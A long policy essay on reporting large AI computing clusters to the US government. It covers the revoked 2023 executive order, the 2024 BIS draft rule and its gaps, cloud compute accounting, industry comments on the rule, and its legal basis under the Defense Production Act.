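# Reporting large computing clusters as a check on AI training on a developer's own machines

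## Why training on one's own machines leaves no outside record

A capacity report is a statement to a government that a large computing cluster exists, where it is and how much computing power it has. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 directed the US Commerce Department to require these reports from anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a very large cluster (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule to implement the requirement (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025).

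The duty to report large computing clusters addressed a practical problem that remains. When a developer trains an AI model on rented machines, the company that rents them out has an account, a bill, and a log of which chips ran and for how long. If the developer uses its own machines instead, only the developer has a record of the training.

### Total work and speed

Training is the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, through an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one step of that arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, and training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model.

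Regulators care about this total because it roughly indicates what a model can do and because they can count it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training compute of notable systems had doubled about every six months, growing some 350 million-fold in thirteen years, and that systems have consistently gained more sophisticated abilities with more compute. It also notes that some specialised systems do impressive things with far less. Chips are physical objects with published specifications, whereas regulators have no comparable way to measure a research team's talent. The 2023 order therefore set its main reporting threshold for models at 10^26 operations.

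Operations per second (FLOP/s) measure how fast a chip or cluster works, while FLOP measures the total number of operations it has performed. Nobody can tell that total from speed alone, just as nobody can tell from a car's top speed how far it went last month. The two abbreviations look similar, and people often confuse them.

The Nvidia H100, which much of the literature uses as its reference chip, is rated at about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Ten thousand H100s have a combined theoretical speed of about 10^19 operations per second. At that speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in ten million seconds, or about 116 days. Twenty thousand chips would do the same work in 58 days.

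Clusters run below their theoretical maximum speed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of that maximum that a task achieves. At a utilisation of 34 per cent, the ten thousand chips would need about 340 days to reach 10^26 operations. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) assumes this percentage when it estimates that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. That estimate looks too high, because about 38,000 would be enough at the same utilisation and the chip's rated 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Any estimate of training compute from chip counts depends on the speed and utilisation it assumes.

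### Why the chips have to be joined

A computing cluster is a group of machines joined by fast networking so that they can work on one task. Each machine, or node, is a computer that usually holds several AI chips. A data centre is the building that houses the machines, and it may hold several clusters. Sastry and colleagues cite a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips that Amazon's cloud division had announced. They estimate that it would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling.

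The networking matters because training a large model is a single job that no one chip can do in a reasonable time. Developers divide the data, and often the model too, among thousands of chips. Each chip works through its share, and then the chips exchange results so that the whole model can be adjusted before the next step. This cycle repeats for weeks or months. If the links are slow, the chips sit idle for much of that time, so a cluster of ten thousand chips may be nearly useless for training one large model even if it can run ten thousand small jobs well.

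Developers have tended to put the chips in one place for the same reason. Heim and colleagues wrote in March 2024 that large systems could only be trained this way with the technology of the time. Sastry and colleagues define a cluster more loosely, as any amount of compute that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. They warn that training spread over many data centres would be harder to detect if it became practical. The order's definition was narrower and counted only machines in a single data centre.

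### What a cloud provider knows about a large job

A cloud provider has to know a fair amount about its customers just to bill them. Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024. They found five kinds of information, some easier for a customer to falsify than others.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Could the customer disguise it? |
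|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses, times of access | Yes | Much of it, with false details |
| Billing data | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster readings | Power draw, traffic between nodes | Yes | In part, probably at a cost in speed |
| Readings from each node | How busy the chips' cores and memory are | Some providers | In part, probably at a cost in speed |
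| Contents of the job | Code, training data, settings | No | Not applicable |

The first two rows together form a job-level record of who ran a task, on how many chips, when and for how long. The billing data are harder to falsify than the customer's identity, because even a customer who gives a false name can hardly use 10,000 chips while the provider's meter shows 1,000.

A provider can calculate an upper limit on a customer's training compute from billing data alone, by multiplying the number of chips, their rated speed and the hours of use. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. The provider can turn the limit into an estimate by assuming a utilisation rate, and can improve the estimate with readings from the chips. The estimate still covers everything the customer ran, so it is an upper limit for any one training run.

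Other readings help to distinguish training from other work. A cluster that answers users' questions constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a cluster in the middle of a training run has little outside traffic and a fairly constant load. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues describe, researchers used readings from more than 3,000 jobs on a computing system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to build software that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. That accuracy is unlikely to hold in a commercial data centre, because in most studies of this sort the researchers ran the jobs themselves on a few hardware set-ups, and nobody was trying to fool the software. Even an error rate of 5 per cent may be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator.

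Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it trained a model with 10^25 operations, but the provider billed it for 10,000 H100s for 116 days, which at 34 per cent utilisation comes to 3.4 × 10^25. The difference may be innocent, since chips may have stood idle, a run may have crashed, or the team may have spent half its time on small experiments. But the regulator can now ask the developer to explain the difference, and can partly check the answer against the provider's other readings. Heim and colleagues liken this to a selective tax audit, in which the authority looks closely only where something seems off.

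This was proposed but never put into practice. The 2023 order sought reports from cloud providers only about training by foreign customers, and left American developers to report their own runs. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the providers' role to domestic customers. They acknowledge that a developer could evade the scheme by splitting its work among several providers so that none of them sees the whole. Providers would have to share information to catch this.

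### When the developer is its own provider

The comparison works because the provider is a separate organization that keeps records for its own reasons, and the developer cannot change them.

On owned infrastructure, meaning machines that the developer owns and runs, there is no outside customer to bill. The company will still have records, because its engineers need to know which job is using which chips, and they monitor the power draw and the network much as a cloud provider does. All the information in the table may therefore exist, and some of it may be better than what a cloud provider has, since the company can also see the code and the data. But the company that holds these records is the one whose report the regulator wants to check. If it understates a training run and hands over logs that agree with the understatement, the match doesn't help the regulator tell whether the report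 is true.

Heim and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They count a firm as a compute provider even if it supplies computing power only to itself, as Meta does, and they say that no company should escape the rules by describing its use as internal. That would establish who must give the regulator a record, but it would not make the record independent. They write that when provider and developer are one firm or close partners, they have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from fast progress. They propose outside scrutiny, extra reporting and a whistleblower scheme, and in the longer run rules that keep providers and their customers sufficiently independent of each other.

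Renting computing power does not guarantee an independent record, because the provider may have a financial stake in the developer. In 2024 OpenAI had close financial ties with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, and both partners also supplied computing power. Evidence from a provider with a large stake in its customer is less convincing than evidence from one with none, but it is still much stronger than a developer's word about itself, because the provider is a separate company with its own accounts and legal exposure.

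Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024 that most AI development took place on rented chips. The leading developers differ in how much they rent. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that, before SpaceX acquired it, Elon Musk's xAI owned most of the computing power it used, and that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams presumably work mostly on their parent companies' machines.

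Those parent companies have a lot of computing capacity. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents (capacity expressed as a number of H100 chips), roughly a quarter of the world's total by Epoch AI's estimate. DeepMind has to share that capacity with Google's cloud customers and with products such as search, in proportions that outsiders do not know. So for several of the most important developers, no separate cloud company has a record of most of their training.

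AI developers that rent computing may also be moving toward running their own machines. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* describes early talks for Anthropic to lease up to 1 gigawatt of capacity directly from a data-centre developer, as part of an effort to rely less on cloud providers. Forlini's (2026) *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* reports that the company's October 2026 filing for a public share offering revealed plans to set up its own data centres. Such arrangements don't always fit neatly into renting or owning, because one company may own the building and another the chips. The regulator mainly needs to know whether a company other than the AI developer still runs the machines and keeps the log.

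### Reporting the machines instead of the job

A capacity report does not depend on there being a customer, because it covers the hardware itself. A company that holds a large cluster has to declare it whether it rents the machines out, trains its own models on them or leaves them switched off. The company still makes the declaration itself, but a false statement about the cluster is riskier than one about what software ran on it, because somebody had to build the installation, fill it with chips and connect it to a power supply.

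A capacity report gives the regulator much less information than a record of individual jobs would. Training compute depends on speed, time and utilisation, and the report covers only speed. It also doesn't show whether the operations went into one large model, many small ones or no training at all. Sastry and colleagues concede that a regulator can learn only "so much" about how chips are used from their location and ownership. Heim and colleagues valued the American reporting duty mainly as a way to identify which companies a regulator should talk to.

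Supporters of cluster reporting may hope for more than this modest use. A regulator might use a company's declared capacity to rule out a training run that the company could not have carried out, or to challenge one that it failed to mention. Whether the regulator could do either depends on what it can conclude from knowing the size of the company's cluster.

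## What the 2023 order and the 2024 draft rule required

Section 4.2(a)(ii) of President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to impose a reporting requirement for computing clusters within 90 days. Because an executive order instructs federal agencies, a cluster's owner would not have to report anything until the department required it through a rule, a survey or some other legal instrument.

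The subparagraph covered companies, individuals and any other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster. Reports had to give each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The word "including" before these three facts made them a minimum, so the Secretary could have asked for more.

Much of the duty's breadth comes from the verb "possess". Acquiring or developing a cluster ends once the company has bought or built it, but possession lasts for as long as the company has the machines. A company that had bought its chips years before the order would therefore still have had something to report. The order defines none of the three verbs, and it can be hard to tell who possesses a cluster when several companies share in it.

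The subparagraph on computing clusters sets no schedule for reports, whereas the neighbouring duty on developers requires information "on an ongoing basis". The subparagraph also doesn't limit the reporting duty by nationality or territory. The order left both points for the Commerce Department to settle.

### The interim threshold

The president asked the Secretary to define which clusters were large enough to report, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to keep the definition up to date. Until the Secretary did so, section 4.2(b)(ii) supplied an interim threshold with three conditions:

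- The machines stood together in a single data centre.
- Networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) connected them.
- Their theoretical maximum speed for training AI was 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips at their rated 16-bit speed.

The machines only had to be "transitively connected". If machine A has a fast link to machine B, and B has one to machine C, then A and C count as connected even without a direct link. Engineers connect large clusters through layers of switches, so a definition that required a direct link between every pair of machines would have covered almost nothing.

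The speed is theoretical, so it does not depend on how heavily the chips are used. An owner could calculate it from the number of chips and the manufacturer's data sheet, and an inspector who counted the chips could repeat the calculation. But data sheets give several speeds for the same chip, and the order did not specify which one to use. The phrase "for training AI" is also ambiguous. It most naturally describes what the hardware can do, in which case a cluster that only answered users' questions would still count.

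### Developers, cluster holders and cloud providers

Section 4.2 contained two other reporting duties that are easy to confuse with this one. Section 4.2(a)(i) applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights) and abilities that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One example is a model that makes it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon.

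These companies had to tell the government about their training activities and how they secured that training. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The interim threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data.

Section 4.2(c) applied to American cloud providers. It directed the Secretary to propose regulations requiring them to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The report would include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run, and foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to give the provider the same information. Until the Secretary set other conditions, a run counted only if it required more than 10^26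 operations and took place on a cluster that met the speed, networking and single-building conditions described above.

The duties on developers and cluster holders rested on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president gather information about industries important to national defence. The duty on cloud providers rested instead on emergency economic powers and a national emergency declared in 2015 over cyberattacks.

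Suppose an American company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on its own cluster, and the cluster was above the threshold. The company itself would have had to send the Commerce Department both a report on the model and a report on the cluster. If it had rented the cluster from an American cloud provider, the provider would have had to report the cluster but not the training run. The provider would have had to report the run only if the customer was foreign.

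The department could have asked American developers which cluster they had used, since it could demand information about any of their training activities. Their answers would have connected the two reports, but the department would still have been relying on what developers told it.

### How BIS proposed to collect the reports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that surveys defence industries and administers export controls, wrote the draft rule. BIS published it in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024 and gave the public a month to comment. The draft would have added section 702.7 to the agency's regulations on industrial surveys. BIS had already sent AI developers a one-off mandatory survey in January 2024, and the new section would have created a standing duty to report.

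BIS presented the rule as a way to assess the defence industry. It argued that military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software would come to depend on dual-use foundation models. BIS said the government therefore needed to know how many American companies were developing such models, planned to develop them or had the hardware to do so, and could then decide whether to stimulate their development. The cluster reports were to form part of this inventory of national capacity. BIS did not propose in the notice to compare a company's hardware with its statements about training, and it had not designed the reports as a check on developers.

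In a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the agency described the rule as a requirement for leading AI developers and cloud providers. The proposed section is broader and does not mention cloud providers at all. It applies to any "covered U.S. person", which means:

- a US citizen or lawful permanent resident;
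- an entity organised under American law, including its foreign branches;
- any individual located in the United States.

The rule would have covered universities and research centres as well as companies. An American company would apparently have had to report a cluster it held abroad through a foreign branch. A foreign-registered company that directly held a cluster in Texas would apparently not have had to report it, because the clause about being located in the United States covered only individuals. If the foreign company had set up an American subsidiary to hold the machines, the rule would have covered them. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It also estimated that new respondents would together spend about 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork.

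A covered person had to notify BIS of two kinds of "applicable activities": conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, and acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster above the threshold. Notices were due by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, and each had to identify activities planned for the following six months.

The draft rule called for notices every three months, each looking six months ahead, so BIS would normally have heard about a planned cluster twice before it arrived. If the rule had been in force in 2025, a company expecting delivery of a large cluster that September would have had to report it in its 15 April notice, which looked ahead to 15 October, and again on 15 July. Comparing the two notices would also have shown whether the company had changed its plans between those dates.

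After receiving the notice, BIS would send the company questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer all of them. The draft sets no deadline for BIS to send the questions. If the notice or the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit, and BIS could keep returning a submission until it was complete. If BIS then asked for clarification, the company would have seven days to reply, though it could ask for more time.

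After notifying BIS once, a company with nothing new to report would have to send an email in each of the next seven quarters affirming that it had no applicable activities. After seven consecutive affirmations, it could stop until it had a new activity to report. Including the quarter of the original notice, it would be in contact with BIS for two years.

### The missing question about location and power

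Under the draft, the first notice would establish only that a company had or planned an applicable activity. The details were to come from its answers to BIS's questions, and the draft lists the topics that those questions had to address:

- activities related to training dual-use foundation models, and the security of that training;
- who owns and holds the models' weights, and how they protect them;
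- the results of red-team tests;
- other information about the safety and reliability of these models, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns.

The first three topics come almost word for word from the duty on developers in section 4.2(a)(i) of the order. None of the four covers a cluster's location or computing power, although the order required companies to report both. Read literally, the list would have had BIS ask about red-team results even when a company owned a cluster but had never trained a model.

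This looks like an oversight. The questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics, and BIS quoted the order's requirement on location and computing power twice in its explanation of the draft, so it would very probably have asked for both. But the proposed regulation did not fully specify what a capacity report would contain. BIS would have given the form of the answers, and any further questions, in instructions to each company after the company sent its notice.

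### What changed between the two texts

| | 2023 order | 2024 draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies, individuals and other organisations | Covered US persons |
| What triggers a report | Acquiring, developing or possessing a cluster | Acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster, or planning to within six months |
| Place | Machines physically together in one data centre | No condition |
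| Networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Theoretical maximum speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
| Facts named for clusters | Existence, location, total computing power | None beyond the activity itself; the rest depends on BIS's questions |
| Schedule | None | Quarterly |

BIS gave no reason for raising the networking level. Commercial network links come in speeds such as 100, 200 and 400 Gbit/s, so a threshold of 300 would cover clusters with 400 Gbit/s links but not those with 200. A company might have chosen slower links to stay outside the rule. Training would have been slower, but a cluster with 200 Gbit/s links can still train large models.

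Dropping the condition about a single data centre, by contrast, widens the rule. Under the order's wording, a company could have put 60,000 H100s in each of two neighbouring buildings, joined them with fast cables and argued that it had two clusters, both too small to report. Under the draft, the two halves would form one cluster of 120,000 chips. However, the proposed section still requires "data center networking", a phrase that BIS left out when it described the same threshold in its request for comments. A company whose buildings were hundreds of miles apart could have argued that the long-distance fibre between them was a different kind of network.

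The change also makes it harder to say where a cluster ends. If all the links are fast enough, transitive connection could turn several of a company's sites into a single cluster with one very large total. A regulator would then need the figure for each site as well as the total, but the draft does not provide for this breakdown.

The draft rule specified speed "without sparsity", one of the details about speed that the order had left open. Some chips can skip part of the arithmetic when a fixed share of the numbers in a calculation are zeros, and manufacturers advertise a higher speed for this case. On the H100 it is twice the ordinary speed, so a company using the higher figure would have reached the threshold with half as many chips. BIS chose the ordinary speed, which suits most training better.

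BIS also added a note that when a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step, as chips often do, this counts as two operations. Without the note, a company with 150,000 H100s might have counted each step as one operation, which would have halved its declared speed and put it below the threshold. Neither text specifies how many bits the chips should use to store each number, which also affects their rated speed.

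The draft rule replaced the order's "possess" with "coming into possession," so a company would have to report gaining a cluster but not continuing to hold one. A company that already had a cluster when the rule took effect would not be acquiring it, developing it or coming into possession of it. A company that did notify BIS of a new cluster could affirm for the next seven quarters that it had no applicable activities, even while running the cluster continuously, and then stop reporting. The proposed section would not clearly require the company to tell anyone if it later moved the machines to another state.

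BIS's explanation of the draft supports the opposite reading. In it, BIS wrote that people "with" models or clusters above the thresholds should notify it every quarter, and that a company would keep reporting for as long as it met the requirements. It also described the seven affirmations as confirming that nothing in the last report had changed. On this reading, a company would have to keep reporting any cluster it still had, and BIS would learn if the cluster moved. But the proposed section, not the explanation, would have become binding, and a company that wanted to report as little as possible could have relied on its wording. BIS might have resolved the conflict in a final rule. Otherwise, its list of clusters would have become less reliable each year, because it would have recorded new clusters much better than later changes to them.

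### Penalties and powers of inspection

The proposed section has no penalty clause of its own, but it would have joined regulations that already had one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reproduces that clause for companies that receive its surveys. If a company fails to answer a survey, BIS may issue a subpoena, and the government may then ask a federal court to enforce it. A person who wilfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

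These penalties apply to anyone who "receives a survey or other request for information". That description fits a company that ignored BIS's follow-up questions more clearly than one that never sent the first notice, because BIS would not have asked the latter for anything. Prosecutors might have relied on the DPA itself, from which the penalties derive, but the draft does not specify how the penalties would apply to a missing notice. The gap matters because the companies with the most to hide would be the most likely to send no notice, and BIS would first have to learn about their clusters another way.

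A $10,000 fine is trivial next to the billions of dollars that a cluster with 100,000 chips costs. The prison term is a more serious threat because it falls on the people who decide not to comply. But prosecutors would have to show that the defendant acted wilfully, and an executive who had relied on one of the draft's ambiguities would have a plausible defence.

Existing regulations under the DPA also allow BIS to inspect a company's books, records, premises and property, and to take sworn testimony. To check a report, an inspector could in principle have visited a declared cluster and counted its chips, or asked for logs of what it had run. The draft rule proposed no inspections or other routine checks on companies' answers.

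BIS would have kept those answers confidential. Under the existing regulations, it may not publish survey responses unless the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads the agency, finds that withholding them would harm the national defence. Outside researchers would therefore not have been able to check the list for missing clusters.

### The revocation

In January 2025, a little over three months after the comment period on the draft rule closed, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 orders and memoranda, including the 2023 AI order (item ggg). The text gives no reason specific to AI. It instructs the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. It does not mention the draft rule, and the quarterly reporting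 duty never began.

The revocation withdrew the president's instruction but left the underlying law in place. BIS had based its draft partly on the DPA and on a 2012 order that delegated the Act's powers to the Commerce Department, and the 2012 order is not among the 78. In a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, the White House confirmed that the 2015 emergency over cyberattacks, the basis for the cloud providers' duty, also remained in effect. A later president could therefore try to restore the reporting duties without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps the DPA's powers in force and the courts accept that those powers extend to AI.

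### Hardware in the current laws and bills

Later American laws and proposals on frontier AI deal mainly with developers and their models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to register, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, describes no duties under the act that concern computing hardware.

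Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar but adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor who saw a developer's internal logs might learn which cluster had run which job, but an audit is not a declaration of hardware to the government. All three state laws apply to developers, so a company that merely holds a large cluster has no obligations under them.

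President Trump and executives of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor and a board committee. None of the four involves reporting hardware, although the chip maker Nvidia is a signatory.

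Three federal proposals would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to verify what developers do and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. In the paper's account, neither bill includes a duty to report clusters.

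The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, make developers set and respect limits on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is the easiest of those inputs to count, and CAISI could hardly enforce a limit on it without knowing what hardware each developer had. The draft would give the government a new reason to collect capacity reports, though Hashim and colleagues mention no requirement to file them. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to take effect.

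## What the 2024 survey and the public comments revealed

While writing the rule, BIS surveyed AI developers in January 2024 and received written comments on the draft that autumn from trade associations, think tanks and advocacy groups.

### The survey of model developers

BIS issued its mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. In its Federal Register notice, BIS said the answers responded to section 4.2(a) of the order, which includes the duty to report large clusters. The White House said the same month that the Commerce Department was already requiring companies to report large clusters as well as powerful models. A legal commentary on Mondaq concludes that the White House was apparently referring to this survey.

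The notice gives no results, not even the number of companies that answered, and BIS does not appear to have published any elsewhere. Confidentiality is one likely reason. With so few respondents, a company could estimate its rivals' capacity even from a national total, by subtracting its own.

Comments from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) give some idea of the survey's questions. SIIA asked BIS to refine the survey's treatment of performance benchmarks, tests for dangerous capabilities, the role of outside evaluators and the idea of a "pause" in development, all of which concern models. SIIA mentioned no question about a cluster's location or speed, although BIS may well have asked one.

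BIS chose survey recipients by the models they developed, so it would have missed any company that owned a large cluster but developed no large models, such as a cloud provider that rents out all its machines. The provider's customer might have received the survey, but might have known only about the part of the cluster it rented. The survey therefore could not have given BIS a full list of clusters, even if every recipient had answered truthfully. The draft rule was better in this respect because it applied to new clusters whatever their purpose and required companies to report them without being asked.

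Chaudhry (2024) wanted BIS to go further. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, pointed out that developers often do not own or control the chips they train on. It proposed a registry to which data centres would report the type and number of their chips, chip makers would report large sales, and developers would report the hardware they had used for each covered training run. BIS could then compare the reports.

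This would have made cluster reporting a check on developers, which BIS had not designed it to be. It would work best for rented machines, where the developer and the data centre are separate companies. A developer with its own data centre would file both the developer's report and the data centre's, so only the chip maker's report would come from another company.

### How much work the reports would take

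BIS's estimates of zero to 15 companies and 5,000 hours of paperwork a year combine models and clusters, so they don't show how many cluster holders it expected.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) divided 5,000 hours by 15 companies to get an average of 333 hours a year each, or about 83 hours per quarterly report. SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) did the same calculation, and all three considered the result too low. Dividing by the largest possible number of companies gives the smallest average, although the Chamber called 333 hours a maximum. If only five companies shared the 5,000 hours, the average would be 1,000.

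CCIA and SIIA cited their members' experience. The Chamber said the time would go into the contributions a company would need from its lawyers and from the teams that run its computers, build its models, test them and forecast customer demand. None of the three associations offered its own estimate.

Even if their complaint is right, it may not be a strong reason to drop the rule. If the true figure were ten times higher, each company would spend about 3,300 hours a year, less than two full-time jobs, while a cluster above the threshold costs billions of dollars. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the rule, also described compliance costs as minimal compared with the cost of running such a cluster (*Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*, 2024).

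Most of the work the Chamber described also concerns models. A company that has installed 100,000 chips knows where they are and how fast they run, but planned clusters are harder to report because a cloud provider would have to predict its customers' needs six months ahead. SIIA also worried about start-ups, but BIS had already answered that small companies don't have enough computing power to reach the thresholds.

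### Quarterly reports and clusters already running

CCIA and SIIA asked for reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter, and the Chamber asked for annual ones. CCIA also wanted 60 days rather than 30 to answer BIS's questions. The Center for AI Policy supported the quarterly schedule. Chaudhry accepted it too, but wanted companies to report unforeseen model behaviour within a week.

How often companies should report clusters depends on how far ahead they have to forecast. If companies filed twice a year and kept the draft's six-month horizon, BIS would still learn of most planned clusters before they were installed, but only once, so it could not see whether plans had changed. With annual filing, a company could plan a cluster in July and install it in October, and BIS might not learn of it until January. BIS could have extended the horizon to a year, but the forecasts would have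 been less reliable.

All three trade associations also noticed that the draft did not make clear what a company had to tell BIS while it continued to run a cluster it had already reported. SIIA and the Chamber asked for clarification. CCIA proposed that, if nothing had changed since the first report, the company should only have to affirm that the cluster was still in operation.

A line confirming each cluster's location and computing power would have helped BIS as well as the companies, because the draft's affirmation did not clearly cover existing clusters. It would take minutes to write and would keep the list current. BIS could then have relaxed the schedule for existing clusters and kept quarterly notices for new ones, though no commenter proposed this.

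### What to measure

SIIA and CCIA complained that companies could calculate compute in several ways. They recommended principles that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, had agreed on after the January survey. Those principles concern the compute used to train a model, which depends on what the developer counts as part of the training. A cluster's theoretical speed is simpler to calculate, but it also needs an agreed method. *The AI Executive Order*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, put the 2023 order's cluster threshold at around 50,000 H100s, half the number that the chip's ordinary 16-bit speed would give.

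The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* raised the more basic objection that compute is a poor measure of risk, because a model trained with little compute can be more dangerous than one trained with a lot. The center, part of a technology-policy think tank, wanted BIS to set thresholds by performance instead. It also feared that the rule would burden open-source projects, which may have many informal contributors and no clear owner of the model.

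Both points apply mainly to the reports on models. BIS wanted to hear about plans, and nobody can measure a model's performance before it exists. A cluster has no performance in the center's sense, since the same machines can train a dangerous model or a harmless one. The center's objection is still a good reason for a regulator not to treat a list of large clusters as a list of dangerous projects. The 100,000 chips have an owner, even though open-source contributors may not know who owns their model. The center conceded that collecting data would help the government understand the industry's capabilities and vulnerabilities.

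### The risk of keeping a list

BIS acknowledged that the information was extremely sensitive and asked how it should collect and store it. Under the draft, companies would send their notices to an ordinary email address. SIIA warned that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately gives little protection once an intruder has access to the inbox. It suggested a secure portal like the one the federal cybersecurity agency CISA uses to collect software makers' security declarations. The Center for AI Policy recommended an encrypted file-sharing platform, and CCIA also wanted something safer than email. BIS could have made this change easily, since the draft already let it choose the form in which companies answered its detailed questions.

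The trade associations also wanted an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, under which the public can request government records. BIS had already said that section 705 of the DPA would protect the answers from disclosure. Stating the exemption in the rule would have reassured companies with little downside.

But legal confidentiality only restrains officials, and a hacker could still steal the register. A complete register would show a foreign intelligence service where the country's largest clusters were and how powerful each one was, which would help it choose sites to spy on or sabotage. It would also contain companies' plans for the next six months, which competitors would like to see. The risk of theft would grow with every cluster added, but the commenters wrote about sensitive reports in general and did not develop this point.

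One reply is that the sites are hard to hide, because 100,000 chips need a very large building and power supply. A thief would gain less from the addresses than from exact chip counts, future plans and security details. BIS could have limited the damage from a theft by asking only for what it needed, as SIIA and CCIA urged, and by storing the cluster reports separately from answers about how companies protect their models' weights.

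That advice conflicts with Chaudhry's proposal, which would register individual chips within each cluster. More detail would help BIS catch a false report but would also make the register more useful to a thief. A simple list of sites and total speeds is a reasonable compromise if BIS can ask for more when something looks wrong.

### Does the Defense Production Act cover civilian clusters?

Even a well-designed rule would have needed a legal basis. Section 705 of the DPA lets the president obtain information from "any person" as necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act, including information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The dispute is over whether this power covers a permanent duty to report clusters that companies built for commercial use.

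The best argument that section 705 authorises recurring reports begins with its text. The section allows the president to act "by regulation" and to "require such reports", and neither phrase implies a single questionnaire. It also lets the president decide what is necessary. BIS supplied the link to national defence by forecasting that the defence industry would come to depend on large AI models.

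The Bureau of Industry and Security had already used section 705 to study civilian industries, in a survey of Chinese-made chips in the supply chains of telecommunications, car and medical-device companies. The reporting duty only required companies to provide information and did not stop them from building or using anything.

Opponents can point to the Act's definition of national defence, which lists programmes such as military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling and space, along with "any directly related activity". A cluster that trains a commercial chatbot does not obviously fit any of these. BIS's argument rested largely on what future models might do for the military. If that is enough to justify the reporting requirement, the government could demand regular reports from almost any industry whose products the armed forces might one day use.

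The duty's permanence is another weakness. The law firm Skadden (2024) observed that BIS already had authority to survey industries and that the rule would add ongoing periodic reporting. Opponents could say that a study ends, and that quarterly reports on safety tests look more like supervision of an industry that Congress never told BIS to supervise. Supporters could answer that the Act mentions studies as only one example of the power, and that BIS cannot track a fast-changing industry with a single survey.

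Morrison Foerster raised the question of presidential authority soon after the 2023 order but did not answer it. The Center for AI Policy supported the rule but urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly. It also suggested that BIS mention critical infrastructure in its reasoning. This was good advice, because the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and BIS had quoted only the earlier part of the definition.

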